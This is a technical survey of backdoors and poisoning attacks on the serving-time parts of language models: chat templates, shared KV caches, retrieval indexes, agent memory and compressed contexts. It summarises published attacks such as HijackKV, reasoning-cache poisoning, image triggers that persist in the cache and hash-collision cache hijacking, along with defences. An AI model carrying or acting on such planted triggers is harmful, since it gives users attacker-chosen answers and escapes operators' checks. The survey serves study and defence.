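# Backdoors in the serving-time memory and retrieval components of language models

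## How a deployed language model answers a request, and what a backdoor is

A deployed language model's answers depend on more than its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Serving the model, or running it for users, also involves a program that formats the conversation, saved results of earlier computation, a searchable store of documents and, in many assistants, notes from past sessions. Any of these can affect an answer without changing the weights.

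A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition holds. The best-known backdoors are in the model's weights, and many detection tools search there. But an attacker can also put a backdoor in state stored outside the weights, which a search of the weights would miss. The following paragraphs trace a single request from arrival to answer to show where this can happen.

### One request, step by step

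When an employee asks her company's AI assistant how many days of unused leave she can carry into next year, her question first goes to the application, which is the software the company runs around the model. The application then gathers anything else the model should read.

Some of this comes from long-term memory, the records that an assistant saves in one session and reads in later ones. One record might state that she works part time. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes six phases in the life of such a record: the system writes it, stores it, retrieves it, acts on it, perhaps shares it with other agents, and forgets it or rolls it back. Software may compress a stored record, merge it with others or evict it. Unless someone sets an expiry rule, the system can retrieve the record in any later session.

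The leave policy itself comes from document retrieval. Ahead of time, indexing software has cut the company's documents into chunks and passed each chunk through a retriever, a separate model that turns text into an embedding. An embedding is a vector, often of several hundred numbers or more, and the retriever's training places similar texts close together. The embeddings, the chunks and the data structure for searching them make up the retrieval index, which lasts until someone rebuilds or edits it. When the question arrives, the retriever embeds it too, and the search compares the question's vector $q$ with each document vector $d$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

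$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k search returns the k chunks with the highest scores, say five, and the rest of the index has no influence on the answer. A planted document can therefore have no effect for months, until someone asks a question close enough to it. This gives an attacker part of the conditional behaviour a backdoor needs.

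The application now holds a list of messages, each with a role such as system or user, but the model reads only a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chat template converts the messages into that sequence. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the template is an executable program that runs on every call, though users generally take it for formatting. In GGUF, a common single-file format for compressed open-weight models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights, so whoever last repackaged the file could have rewritten it. That is often a third party, because the original developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the compressed versions to the community. The template remains in use for as long as the operator uses the file.

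Next comes prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt. In each attention layer the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of token $t$ with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

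Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. A token's key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and its value is the information that this weight applies to. The model computes both without using any later text, so they do not change when more text follows, and the server can store them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token.

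Servers also reuse cached states between requests. Every request to the leave assistant begins with the same instructions, so the server can compute the keys and values for them once. OpenAI allows reuse only when the entire beginning matches, and its cache stores the key and value tensors (arrays of numbers), not the tokens. For its recent models, developers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and the company may keep entries longer. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which each use renews, and a one-hour option.

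vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documents the scheme of an open-source serving engine. vLLM divides the cache into blocks and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint, of its tokens and of everything before them. When it needs room, it evicts the blocks that have gone unused longest. An operator who wants to separate customers can add a salt, a value that enters the hash, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks. The fingerprint covers the text, though, and not the numbers in the block. If someone overwrote those numbers, the server would still find the block under its proper label.

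Some systems use one or both of two further stores. When a conversation grows too long, the application may replace its older part with a compressed context memory, a short substitute for the full text. A few recent models also read from a memory table during computation. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with about 51 billion parameters. The model looks up learned vectors by short sequences of tokens, and a gate sets how strongly each vector affects the computation. The table can be stored in ordinary server memory, separately from the weights on the accelerator chips.

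Then the model generates its answer one token at a time, adding each token's keys and values to the cache. An agent, which is a model that can also act through software tools, may call a tool and add the result to the text it reads. Finally, the system may write new memories. The employee can ask it to remember something, but according to Lin and colleagues, the assistant may also save a summary of the dialogue, record what it observed on a web page, or receive a memory from another agent. Text from a stranger can therefore enter the assistant's memory, and the assistant later reads it as its own record.

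### Trigger, dormancy and success rate

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor as an implanted rule that produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and changes nothing on clean input. The trigger can be a phrase, several small strings scattered across a conversation, or fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. In a system with memory and retrieval, it can also be a topic or the arrival of a particular record.

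Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives the definition a form that one can measure. Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ carries the trigger, and $B(x)=1$ if the system responds with the attacker's intended behaviour. Two rates matter:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[B=1 \mid V=1], \qquad \text{false-activation rate} = \Pr[B=1 \mid V=0]$$

A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and rarely produces the attacker's output when the trigger is absent. Kaneko requires both because a model that gave the attacker's output to every input would have a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor.

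Dormancy is how closely a backdoored system behaves like a clean one when the trigger is absent. It covers both the false-activation rate and any loss of ordinary quality. In their memory-table experiment, Fogel and colleagues report 96.6% attack success, 0.1% false activation and 99.6% accuracy on clean inputs for a small test model. How well such a backdoor would stay hidden in service also depends on how rare the trigger is. If one request in 10,000 carried the trigger, 10,000 requests would produce about one intended activation and ten accidental ones at these rates, and a careful operator might notice the ten. Results from small tests also need caution, because zero false activations in 300 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

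Prompt injection is different from a backdoor. In ordinary prompt injection, someone writes instructions into text that the model will read, either in a message or, indirectly, in a document or web page. The instructions take effect when the model reads them, without any further signal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists indirect prompt injection, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate classes. An injected instruction becomes a backdoor if the assistant saves it and acts on it only when a later session meets a condition.

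Poisoning, which means placing attacker-made content in data that a system will use, can also work without a trigger. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks with and without one. A method named AGGD searches for a single passage that ranks high for unseen questions across many fields, so it needs no trigger. Others, such as BadRAG, tie a poisoned passage to an attacker-chosen trigger. Testing with ordinary questions has a fair chance of exposing a passage that works without a trigger, but may never retrieve one that needs it. The distinction is less sharp than these examples suggest, because top-k search makes every document's effect depend on the question. In a backdoor, the attacker has chosen the condition and the system behaves normally outside it.

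### Backdoors in trained weights

Backdoors are older than today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* traces them to a hidden Trojan that Geigel put into a neural network in 2013, but Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the field much of its vocabulary in *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who pays an outsider to train a model and checks the result only for accuracy. Their street-sign detector read stop signs as speed limits when a certain sticker was present, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. When they retrained a backdoored US detector on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues extended this research to language models in *Sleeper Agents*, work from the AI company Anthropic. A range of safety training methods failed to remove the planted behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored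 language models at scale* (2026).

By 2026, defenders could do much more against some backdoors. Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of the data that installed the backdoor, then searches those fragments for likely triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that had a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It works less well when the malicious output varies, and it needs access to the model files. Another method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases close to the trigger of a public sleeper-agent model, but none of them activated the backdoor.

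Kaneko proved that if an attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct the rule, because the defender can learn it by running the same training procedure that taught it to the model. The defender still has to obtain triggered examples, and the proof does not cover an attacker who edits weights directly. That exception matters because Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of feedforward networks that remain statistically undetectable even to someone who holds every weight. Their backdoor lets its owner find distant inputs that the network maps to unusually close outputs, which is quite different from making a chat assistant respond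 to a hidden phrase.

None of this work covers the stores in the walkthrough above. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that Microsoft's scanner does not inspect external memory or the state of the software around the model.

### Three attacker positions

Experiments on serving-time backdoors differ most in what the attacker can access. One kind of attacker is a supplier, who makes or repackages a component before the operator runs it. The component may be a model file, a template, a retriever, a ready-made index, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. The supplier can set every number in the component but usually loses access to it on delivery. Gu and colleagues' dishonest trainer is a supplier, and so is the attacker Fogel and colleagues assume for chat templates, who alters no weights, sees no training data and has no control over the victim's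 machines.

Someone with access to the serving machines, such as an administrator or an intruder, can overwrite live state, including cached keys and values that no outsider could set directly. Assuming an attacker has this access is a strong assumption, because they could already do plenty of harm by simpler means. A backdoor matters here only if it adds to what they can already do, such as by giving them control that survives after the operator has shut them out and restored the weights but left the stored data in place.

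An ordinary user, or someone who writes content that the system reads, controls only text, from which the serving software computes the embeddings, cache entries and memory records. Text alone can be enough for an attack. Lin and colleagues cite one attack that plants lasting records through normal queries alone and another that needs only a web page the agent happens to visit. In 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, the attacker acts first on stored content, before any retrieval.

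A check of the main weights, meaning a comparison of every parameter with a trusted copy, covers little of what these attackers can reach:

| Component | Contents | Who can write it | Covered by a check of the main weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Parameters from training | Trainer, repackager, anyone with write access to the servers | Yes |
| Chat template | Program that turns messages into tokens | Model supplier, repackager, operator | No, unless the check covers the whole file |
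| Adapter | Small set of extra weights | Adapter supplier, operator | No |
| Memory table | Learned vectors, with the parameters that feed them into the model | Model supplier, or a separate table supplier | Only if the check includes the table and those parameters |
| KV cache | Keys and values of tokens already read | Serving software, from prompt text; directly, only someone with machine access | No |
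| Compressed context memory | Short stand-in for a long text | Compression software, from text by users and outside authors | No |
| Retriever | Weights of the embedding model | Retriever supplier, or the operator who fine-tunes it | No, it is a separate model |
| Retrieval index | Embeddings, document chunks and search structure | Indexing software, from documents by staff, customers or the public | No |
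| Long-term memory | Facts, preferences and procedures from past sessions | The assistant, from user messages, tool results and other agents | No |

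## Attention caches reused between requests

The keys and values in a KV cache depend on the preceding text, so the same paragraph produces different keys and values in two requests with different openings. Most servers therefore reuse cached state only when everything before it matches too. Some newer systems relax that rule to save computation, which lets one user's text influence another user's answer.

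### Why cached state depends on earlier text

A transformer's first attention layer computes a token's key and value from the token and its position. In later layers, the key and value also depend on the preceding text, because earlier layers have mixed information from that text into the token's vector.

A toy model with two layers shows the effect. Each token is a single number, and the value that a layer stores for a token is the number entering that layer. The layer then averages the values of the token and all earlier tokens, with equal weights, and adds the average to the number that came in. Suppose token X is 2 and token P is 6:

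| | X read alone | X read after P |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer value of X | 2 | 2 |
| First-layer average at X | 2 | (6 + 2)/2 = 4 |
| Second-layer value of X | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The software now deletes P and its cache entries but keeps those of X. The second-layer value of X stays at 6 because the software reuses stored values instead of recomputing them. A question token Q, equal to 0, arrives next. Its first-layer average is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so its second-layer value is 1. The second layer then averages the values of X and Q to get (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. If the model had read X without P, the result would have been (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If the model answers yes above 3 and no below it, P has changed the answer from no to yes, even though P is no longer in the prompt or the cache.

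Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, call the state computed in context the conditioned cache and the state computed alone the plain cache. The difference between them is

$$\Delta_X = C_X^{\text{cond}} - C_X^{\text{plain}}$$

In the example, the difference is (2, 6) − (2, 4) = (0, 2), with the first layer listed first. For any numbers p and x, the second-layer difference is (p − x)/2, so whoever chooses P can make it as large as they like.

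Real models give an attacker less direct control, but the difference is large there too. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put various openings before a text and found that its keys changed by about 50% and its values by about 25%, compared with the text alone. In a separate test, 20% noise in the cache was enough to change the model's output.

Software can move a cached text to a new place in a prompt. Many models encode position by rotating each key, so the software undoes the old rotation and applies a new one. This corrects the position, but the keys and values are still influenced by the text that preceded the cached text in the original prompt.

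### Exact-prefix and position-independent reuse

OpenAI and vLLM reuse cached keys and values only when the reused tokens and everything before them match the new request exactly. A second user therefore gets the keys and values that her own request would have produced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to edit the cache to influence her through it. In the toy example, the server would supply the 6 only to a request that begins with P.

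The rule wastes work when two employees ask about the same policy document after different opening messages, because the server must process the document twice. Position-independent reuse avoids this by storing chunks of text with their cached states and reusing those states wherever the same tokens occur. *CacheBlend* (2024) applied the idea to retrieved documents and recomputed some entries in the new context to recover accuracy. *QCFuse* (2026) describes a system that computes a cache for each chunk in advance, fetches the chunks that a request needs, adjusts their positions, joins them and recomputes selected entries. The joined cache still differs from the one the model would compute by reading the whole prompt.

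The server compares only the chunk's tokens, so it could store the 6 that X acquired in an attacker's request and reuse it for someone whose prompt contains X but not P. A text filter would detect nothing, because that person's prompt and the text the server matched are both harmless.

This can happen only if the server stores state that it computed while processing a user's request. If it instead encodes each chunk alone before serving begins, the stored value of X is always 4. That value is still wrong when something precedes X in the prompt, and it can reduce accuracy, but no user has influenced it. Zhu and colleagues place *CacheBlend* and several similar retrieval systems in this safer group.

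### HijackKV

HijackKV, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, requires only an ordinary user account on a service that shares a position-independent cache between users. The attacker cannot read or edit the cache, the model's weights or the victim's prompt. He submits an optimised text followed by a passage that other people are likely to use, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The service stores the passage's cache, computed with the attacker's text as context, and reuses it when another user sends a request containing the same passage. In the main experiments, the attacker also has a local copy of the same model, which he uses to prepare the text.

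The experiments used three models of about 8 billion parameters and 200 questions from each of several general and medical question-answering benchmarks. The researchers picked a wrong answer to each question in advance as the attacker's target. Poisoned entries covered 30% of the victim's context, and the server recomputed either none of the matched entries or 10% of them. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94%, which matches the average rate at which the answer changed at all. In their results, the model gave the attacker's target answer about 90% of the time on average.

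The attack succeeds mainly because its text is optimised. In one comparison, the optimised text succeeded every time, while random text of the same length never did. A plain passage of misinformation still succeeded in 23.5% of trials, so even an unsophisticated attacker could have some effect. The influence also fades slowly. The attacker's chosen answer still appeared in 55% of trials on average when 1,024 tokens of unrelated conversation came before the target question, and in 47% with 2,048 tokens.

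Zhang and colleagues then tested whether recomputing more of the matched entries would help. The table gives the share of trials that produced the attacker's chosen answer. The second column averages three methods: random selection and the selection rules of two existing systems. The last two columns show methods meant as defences. The first combines the two existing rules, and the second recomputes the entries that receive the most attention from the user's question. Overhead is relative to the combined method at 20%.

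| Matched entries recomputed | Average of three methods | Combined rules (cost) | Highest attention (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | | |
| 20% | 78% | 73% (1.00) | 49.5% (1.15) |
| 30% | 70% | | |
| 40% | 54% | 54.5% (1.84) | 35.5% (2.06) |
| 50% | 39% | | |
| 60% | | 29% (2.63) | 22.5% (2.97) |
| 80% | | 11.5% (3.53) | 13% (4.02) |

An operator who recomputes entries only until accuracy recovers would stop too early to block the attack. On the benchmark in the second column, the model answered 73% of questions correctly without reuse and 58% with reuse but no recomputation. Recomputing 30% of the entries brought accuracy back to between 69% and 72%, but the attack still succeeded in 70% of trials. Recomputing 80% mostly stops the attack, but the server then repeats four fifths of the work that reuse was meant to save. An attacker who prepared for recomputation raised success by up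 to 19%, so the worst case is higher than these success rates. Compressing the cache barely helped. Attack success averaged 97% across several compression methods, because they tend to keep the most influential entries, including the poisoned ones.

Success was much lower when the attacker prepared the text on a different model. Text optimised on Llama-3.1-8B changed about three quarters of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 37% of the time. For two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, that rate was about 13%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that capable models represent text in similar ways and that weaker ones differ. This cannot fully explain the results, because Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly below Qwen3-4B on the underlying questions but gave the chosen answer 44% of the time. Sharing a model family probably matters too.

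When a second group, Zhu and colleagues, ran HijackKV on science and programming tasks with a smaller optimisation budget, its success rate ranged from 2% to 68%. The 94% should therefore not be read as a general success rate.

The attack also requires that the cache not already hold a clean entry for the passage. A popular passage probably has one, while the server may evict an obscure passage's entry before anyone reuses it. Zhang and colleagues consider moderately shared material, such as internal documents and code files, the most practical target. They acknowledge that the attack has little relevance where the system encodes chunks separately, and that measuring the risk would require records of real traffic. Before publication, they informed the founders of a startup that sells position-independent caching. They propose, as one safeguard, recomputing part of a stored chunk and not reusing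 the chunk if the result differs too much from the stored version.

HijackKV resembles a backdoor in that the poisoned state does nothing until a request contains the right passage. The attacker also prepares that state for a particular question, although the attack still succeeded 94% of the time when the question was reworded. The success rates cover only this target question. The experiments do not measure whether or how often the poisoned passage would also spoil answers to other questions, which users might soon notice.

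### Reused reasoning

Some systems reuse their own past answers as well as documents. Log-augmented generation saves the cached state of earlier answers and loads the most similar ones when a new question arrives. It keeps the state of the final answer and discards the reasoning before it. The saved state is therefore a conditioned cache by design, and it can improve later answers because it retains some of the reasoning.

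Zhu and colleagues show how an attacker could use this with R²ECAP, an attack that works entirely through the chat interface. The attacker leads the model through misleading reasoning to an answer that looks harmless, then saves the answer to a store that other users share. The system discards the reasoning but keeps its effect on the answer's keys and values. In 91% of trials, the researchers found a two-step conversation of adequate quality within 20 calls to the model. When they added a third step, only 27% of trials succeeded.

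Zhu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two programming benchmarks. When the attacker knew the victim's exact question, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of this success comes from the visible text, because the saved answer contains the attacker's target. To check whether the discarded reasoning also contributed, the researchers encoded the same saved answer without it. The attack then succeeded less often for every model and benchmark, so the reasoning did contribute.

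A further experiment removed the target from the saved text. It used 96 pairs of reasoning passages that differed only in the value they named, followed by a passage that named neither value. In 83 pairs, the model's preference, measured as the relative probability of two candidate answers, shifted toward the value in the discarded reasoning. This is weaker evidence than a changed answer in an ordinary conversation.

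When the victim asked a different but related question, success fell to between 16% and 46%. The highest rates, 37% to 46%, came from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where the attacker wanted the same change in every related program. The GPQA rates of 20% to 24% are not evidence that the attack worked, because each question has four options and random guessing would pick the attacker's option 25% of the time. The test store also contained only attack traces, whereas the three entries retrieved from a real store could include legitimate ones.

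The GPQA groups came closest to testing an attacker-chosen trigger word, since the questions in each group shared only one word. Because the attack failed that test, R²ECAP is better described as poisoning that takes effect through retrieval than as a demonstrated backdoor. It is still hard to detect. A common detector of malicious prompts, which read only the saved answers, flagged just 1% of them. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking everything that contributed to the cache, including the reasoning, before the system stores it. Re-encoding the answer alone would remove the hidden influence, but also any useful information the cached state retained from honest reasoning.

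### Images that act after removal

The clearest backdoor of this kind works within a single conversation. A web-browsing agent may read an image from a stranger, and software may later drop the image to save space while keeping the cached state of the turns that followed. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the image could still control an answer after being dropped, in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*.

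Earlier research produced images with tiny changes that make a model behave normally until the user asks a particular kind of question, such as which stock to buy, and then give the attacker's recommendation. Those images stopped working once the model could no longer attend to them. Dobre and colleagues optimised new ones to leave their influence in the states of later tokens. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights to prepare the image, but afterwards only has to get the model to read it.

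On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that reads images, the attack succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of conversations when the target was a stock or a political party, and in 40% to 60% when it was one of two consumer products. A conversation counted as a success only if the recommendation appeared after the trigger question and in none of the earlier replies. On Gemma-4-12B, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of conversations with up to three ordinary turns before the trigger, and in 73% with six. The Gemma model's ordinary replies scored close to a clean model's, 0.97 against 1.00, even when the researchers graded only the worst reply in each conversation.

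Some systems shorten a long conversation by having the model write a summary and keeping only the summary's cached state. The attack survived this summarization in 89% of conversations if the image was still visible while the model wrote the summary, and in 70% if the software had removed it after the first turn. These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers prepared three versions of each image and reported whichever did best in the evaluation itself. The rates fell to 64% and 57% when success also required sensible replies and a coherent summary.

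Dobre and colleagues kept the text of a conversation fixed and swapped its cache to find out where the influence was. The trigger never produced the attacker's recommendation with a cache built from the clean image, but with one built from the altered image it did so in 57% or 92% of cases, depending on how they had optimised the image, even when the text came from a clean conversation. The influence is therefore in the cache. Recomputing the cache without the image removes it, but takes time and can lower accuracy on long tasks.

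This attack meets the full definition of a backdoor. It affects the conversation in which the model read the image, and would reach other users only if a system shared the resulting state with them.

### Attacks that write to the cache directly

Three further attacks require the attacker to alter cached numbers in a running system, and none of them plants behaviour that appears only when a condition is met.

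*CacheTrap* (2025) describes the smallest change, a single flipped bit in one cached value vector. The attacker must know the model's architecture but not its weights, and be able to cause an error at a chosen place in the server's memory. On five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the flip made the model output the attacker's chosen category or option in at least 97% of cases. Accuracy without the flip did not change, since the attack does not alter the weights or inputs.

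Its designers call this a Trojan, but the bit flip is both the trigger and the attack. Nothing remains in the system between attacks, so the attacker has to cause a new error for each request they want to change. The high success rates come from flips simulated in software. On real hardware, the researchers reproduced one bit flip in a graphics processor's memory, which falls far short of hitting a chosen bit during a live request. Error-correcting memory is the main defence, although it can slow machine-learning work by 3% to 10% and other researchers have found ways around it. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) examines a related problem, flipped bits in a cache block that many requests share.

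In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) replaced whole stretches of a cache. While a model was explaining how to make espresso, they overwrote its most recent cached states with states from an explanation of how stars evolve. The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations. All 64 overwrote every layer, and overwriting only a quarter of the layers never changed the topic.

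In some runs the change was delayed. One model kept writing about coffee for about 800 tokens before switching to stars. This delay differs from a backdoor's dormancy because the attacker had not chosen any condition for the switch. The experiment used only one pair of topics. Ganesh and colleagues note that an attacker might instead edit a cached prefix in storage, before the server reuses it. That would be closer to a backdoor, because the altered state would stay in storage until a matching request arrived. However, they tested only changes made while the model was writing.

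Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, studied cruder damage, which they call Malicious Token Injection. They added noise to cached keys, set keys to zero or rotated them. If an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to a key $k$, the attention score for a query $q$ changes by

$$q \cdot (k+\delta) - q \cdot k = q \cdot \delta \le \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

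before scaling, so the size of the change limits its immediate effect. Large changes did great harm. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 77.4 to 7.2. This is general degradation without a trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The paper also tests three defences, but accuracy was 60% both with and without them under the mild attack that the researchers used, so the test says nothing about whether the defences work.

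### Flawed cache keys

Exact-prefix reuse is safe only if the server can tell prefixes apart. Servers usually compare hashes, so a weak hash function lets an attacker construct a different text that the server treats as the original. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such weaknesses in several serving programs, including vLLM 0.6.4. Finding a text with a matching hash took them about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost roughly five cents.

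One test used a false system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation in an application) constructed to have the same hash as the genuine one. The server then used the false prompt's cached state for requests containing the genuine prompt, and the model's answers changed. As with HijackKV, the attack works only if the genuine prompt is not already cached, and a busy application keeps its system prompt cached constantly. However, many chat services include the date in that prompt, so each day's version needs a new cache entry, which gives the attacker a chance to fill it first.

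This attack would affect everyone who uses the application, so it is much less selective than a backdoor. Another test by Wu and colleagues was more selective. They set up a model to review code, and it correctly warned about a program that imported a malicious package. They then submitted a harmless program constructed to have the same hash, followed by the malicious one. The server reused the harmless program's state, and the warning disappeared. Until the server evicts that cache entry, the model will miss one program chosen by the attacker, which fits the definition of a backdoor. The evidence is a demonstration, however, and not a measured success rate.

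A similar attack worked with images. vLLM hashed an image's pixel data without its dimensions, so a picture and a distorted version of it could share a cache entry. A model that should have blocked pictures of dogs approved one after processing a version too distorted to recognise. Wu and colleagues also attacked caches that compare embeddings to find similar questions and return their stored answers whole.

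Fixing these flaws takes little extra computation. Adding a secret random number to the hash prevents attackers from preparing matches in advance, and Wu and colleagues estimate that finding a match by trial and error would then cost about $88 million. Using SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, makes matches practically impossible to find and adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. vLLM now offers both options, and its image hashes account for the image's dimensions.

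Better hashes do not stop HijackKV, because the server already identifies the text correctly. The problem is the context in which it computed the cached state. Giving each customer a separate salt would prevent both kinds of attack between customers, but not between colleagues who share a salt. Those colleagues are the people most likely to send the same documents.

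## Compressed context memories

Ordinary caching saves computation but not memory, because the server still keeps keys and values for every token. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes to store them for a single text of 128,000 tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip, lengthening each context from about 1,000 tokens to 120,000 cut total output by a factor of 77. Many operators therefore replace a long context with something shorter.

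When the model is given the full text, an auditor can read that text, or recompute its cache and compare the result with the stored cache. Some compressed memories that replace the text rule out one of these checks, and a trained cache makes both difficult.

### Four ways to shorten a context

The most compute-intensive method trains a small KV cache in advance for a particular collection of documents. Eyuboglu and colleagues call the result a Cartridge. A less compute-intensive method uses an encoder, a network that turns a text into a few vectors that the main model reads instead of the text. The In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE) always produces the same number of vectors, while ARC-Encoder produces more for longer texts. A related method condenses a prompt into a few virtual tokens, called gist tokens.

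Eviction keeps part of the ordinary cache and drops the rest. SnapKV, for example, keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eviction from merging, which adds the value vectors of discarded tokens to those of retained ones, and from quantisation, which stores the numbers at lower precision. The fourth method, common in agent software, is a written summary.

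| Method | What the system stores | Can a person read it? | Can an operator rebuild it exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cache | Trained keys and values for every layer | No | Not from the documents alone |
| Encoder | A few memory vectors | No | Nearly, with the same encoder and text |
| Eviction | Some of the text's own keys and values | Partly, if the software lists the retained tokens | Nearly, with the full prompt, the same model and the same rule |
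| Written summary | Text | Yes | Usually not, because the wording varies |

A trained cache is hard to rebuild because its training uses randomly sampled conversations. Someone would need those conversations, the starting values and every training setting, and small differences in hardware arithmetic could still change the result. Eviction is normally deterministic, but repeating it requires more than the document, since SnapKV's choice depends on the question at the end of the prompt. Merging can also be random, as in CaM, the method Ma and colleagues tested, which randomly chooses which entries to merge.

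Stored context also varies in how readable it is. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) recovered text directly from ordinary caches, most reliably from the first layer of models in which every attention head has its own keys and values. A trained cache has no underlying sequence of tokens to recover. A summary is fully readable only if the software passes it on as text. In Dobre and colleagues' image attack, the software kept the summary's cached state instead, and the hidden influence survived in it.

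### Training a cache on documents

Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained a cache to predict the next token of the documents. The cache memorised them using 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache, but the model could do little except recite them. Their solution, called self-study, trains the cache on conversations that the model generates. Software picks a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens and gives the model a generic instruction, such as to ask a question about it. The same model then answers with the chunk in view.

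Training compares two copies of the model on these conversations. The teacher reads the chunk followed by the conversation. The student reads the conversation with only the small cache, $Z$, in front of it. At each position both copies assign a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts $Z$ to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's:

$$\min_Z \sum_{(x,c)} \sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\|\, F_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

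Here $c$ is a chunk, $x$ is a conversation about it, $F$ is the model, and $F_Z$ is the same model with the cache loaded. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the teacher gives 90% to one drug dose and 10% to another, while the student gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training changes only the keys and values in $Z$, not the model's weights.

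Across the benchmarks, these caches matched the answer quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average, and a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving reached about 10 times on LongHealth, a set of questions about long fictional patient records, and 100 times on questions about research papers. In a blog post on the work, also called *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora report LongHealth accuracy of 55.1% for a 0.96-gigabyte cache and 47.7% for a 52-megabyte one.

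Training a good cache takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so it is worthwhile only when many people ask about the same documents. Organisations therefore have a reason to train a cache once and share it, which would make whoever trained it a supplier. The recipient would learn little about the cache from a general benchmark, because a cache trained on one subject barely affects answers on others. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was 54.7% with a small cache and 54.3% with one about six times larger.

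### Keys, values and combined caches

In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) found that training a Cartridge mostly changes the values, which often rotated ten times as far as the keys between checkpoints. Diaz then replaced the keys in caches trained on LongHealth with keys from caches trained on unrelated text. Out of 200 questions, the number answered correctly fell from 76 to 68 with Llama 3.1 8B, from 60 to 57 with Llama 3.2 3B, and from 71 to 57 with Qwen3-4B. Guessing would get about 40 right.

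Diaz concludes that keys act as interchangeable routers and that values hold most of the compressed content. The swap did more harm than the totals show, since with Llama 3.1 8B, only 34 of the 68 correct answers were to questions that the original cache had also got right. Both caches in each swap started from the same text, which may be why their keys were so similar. Still, an audit that examined only the keys would probably miss most of what a trained cache contains.

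Users may want to load several caches at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained each cache on one company's annual report, then joined pairs of caches without further training. The model predicted reference answers to questions about both companies better with the joined caches than with a single cache or a truncated text. Loading 20 caches together worked poorly in *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026), where each cache was trained on one LongHealth patient. Qwen3-8B answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right patient's cache loaded, but 26.0% with all 20. That is close to the 20% expected from guessing and below the 37.5% it scored with no records.

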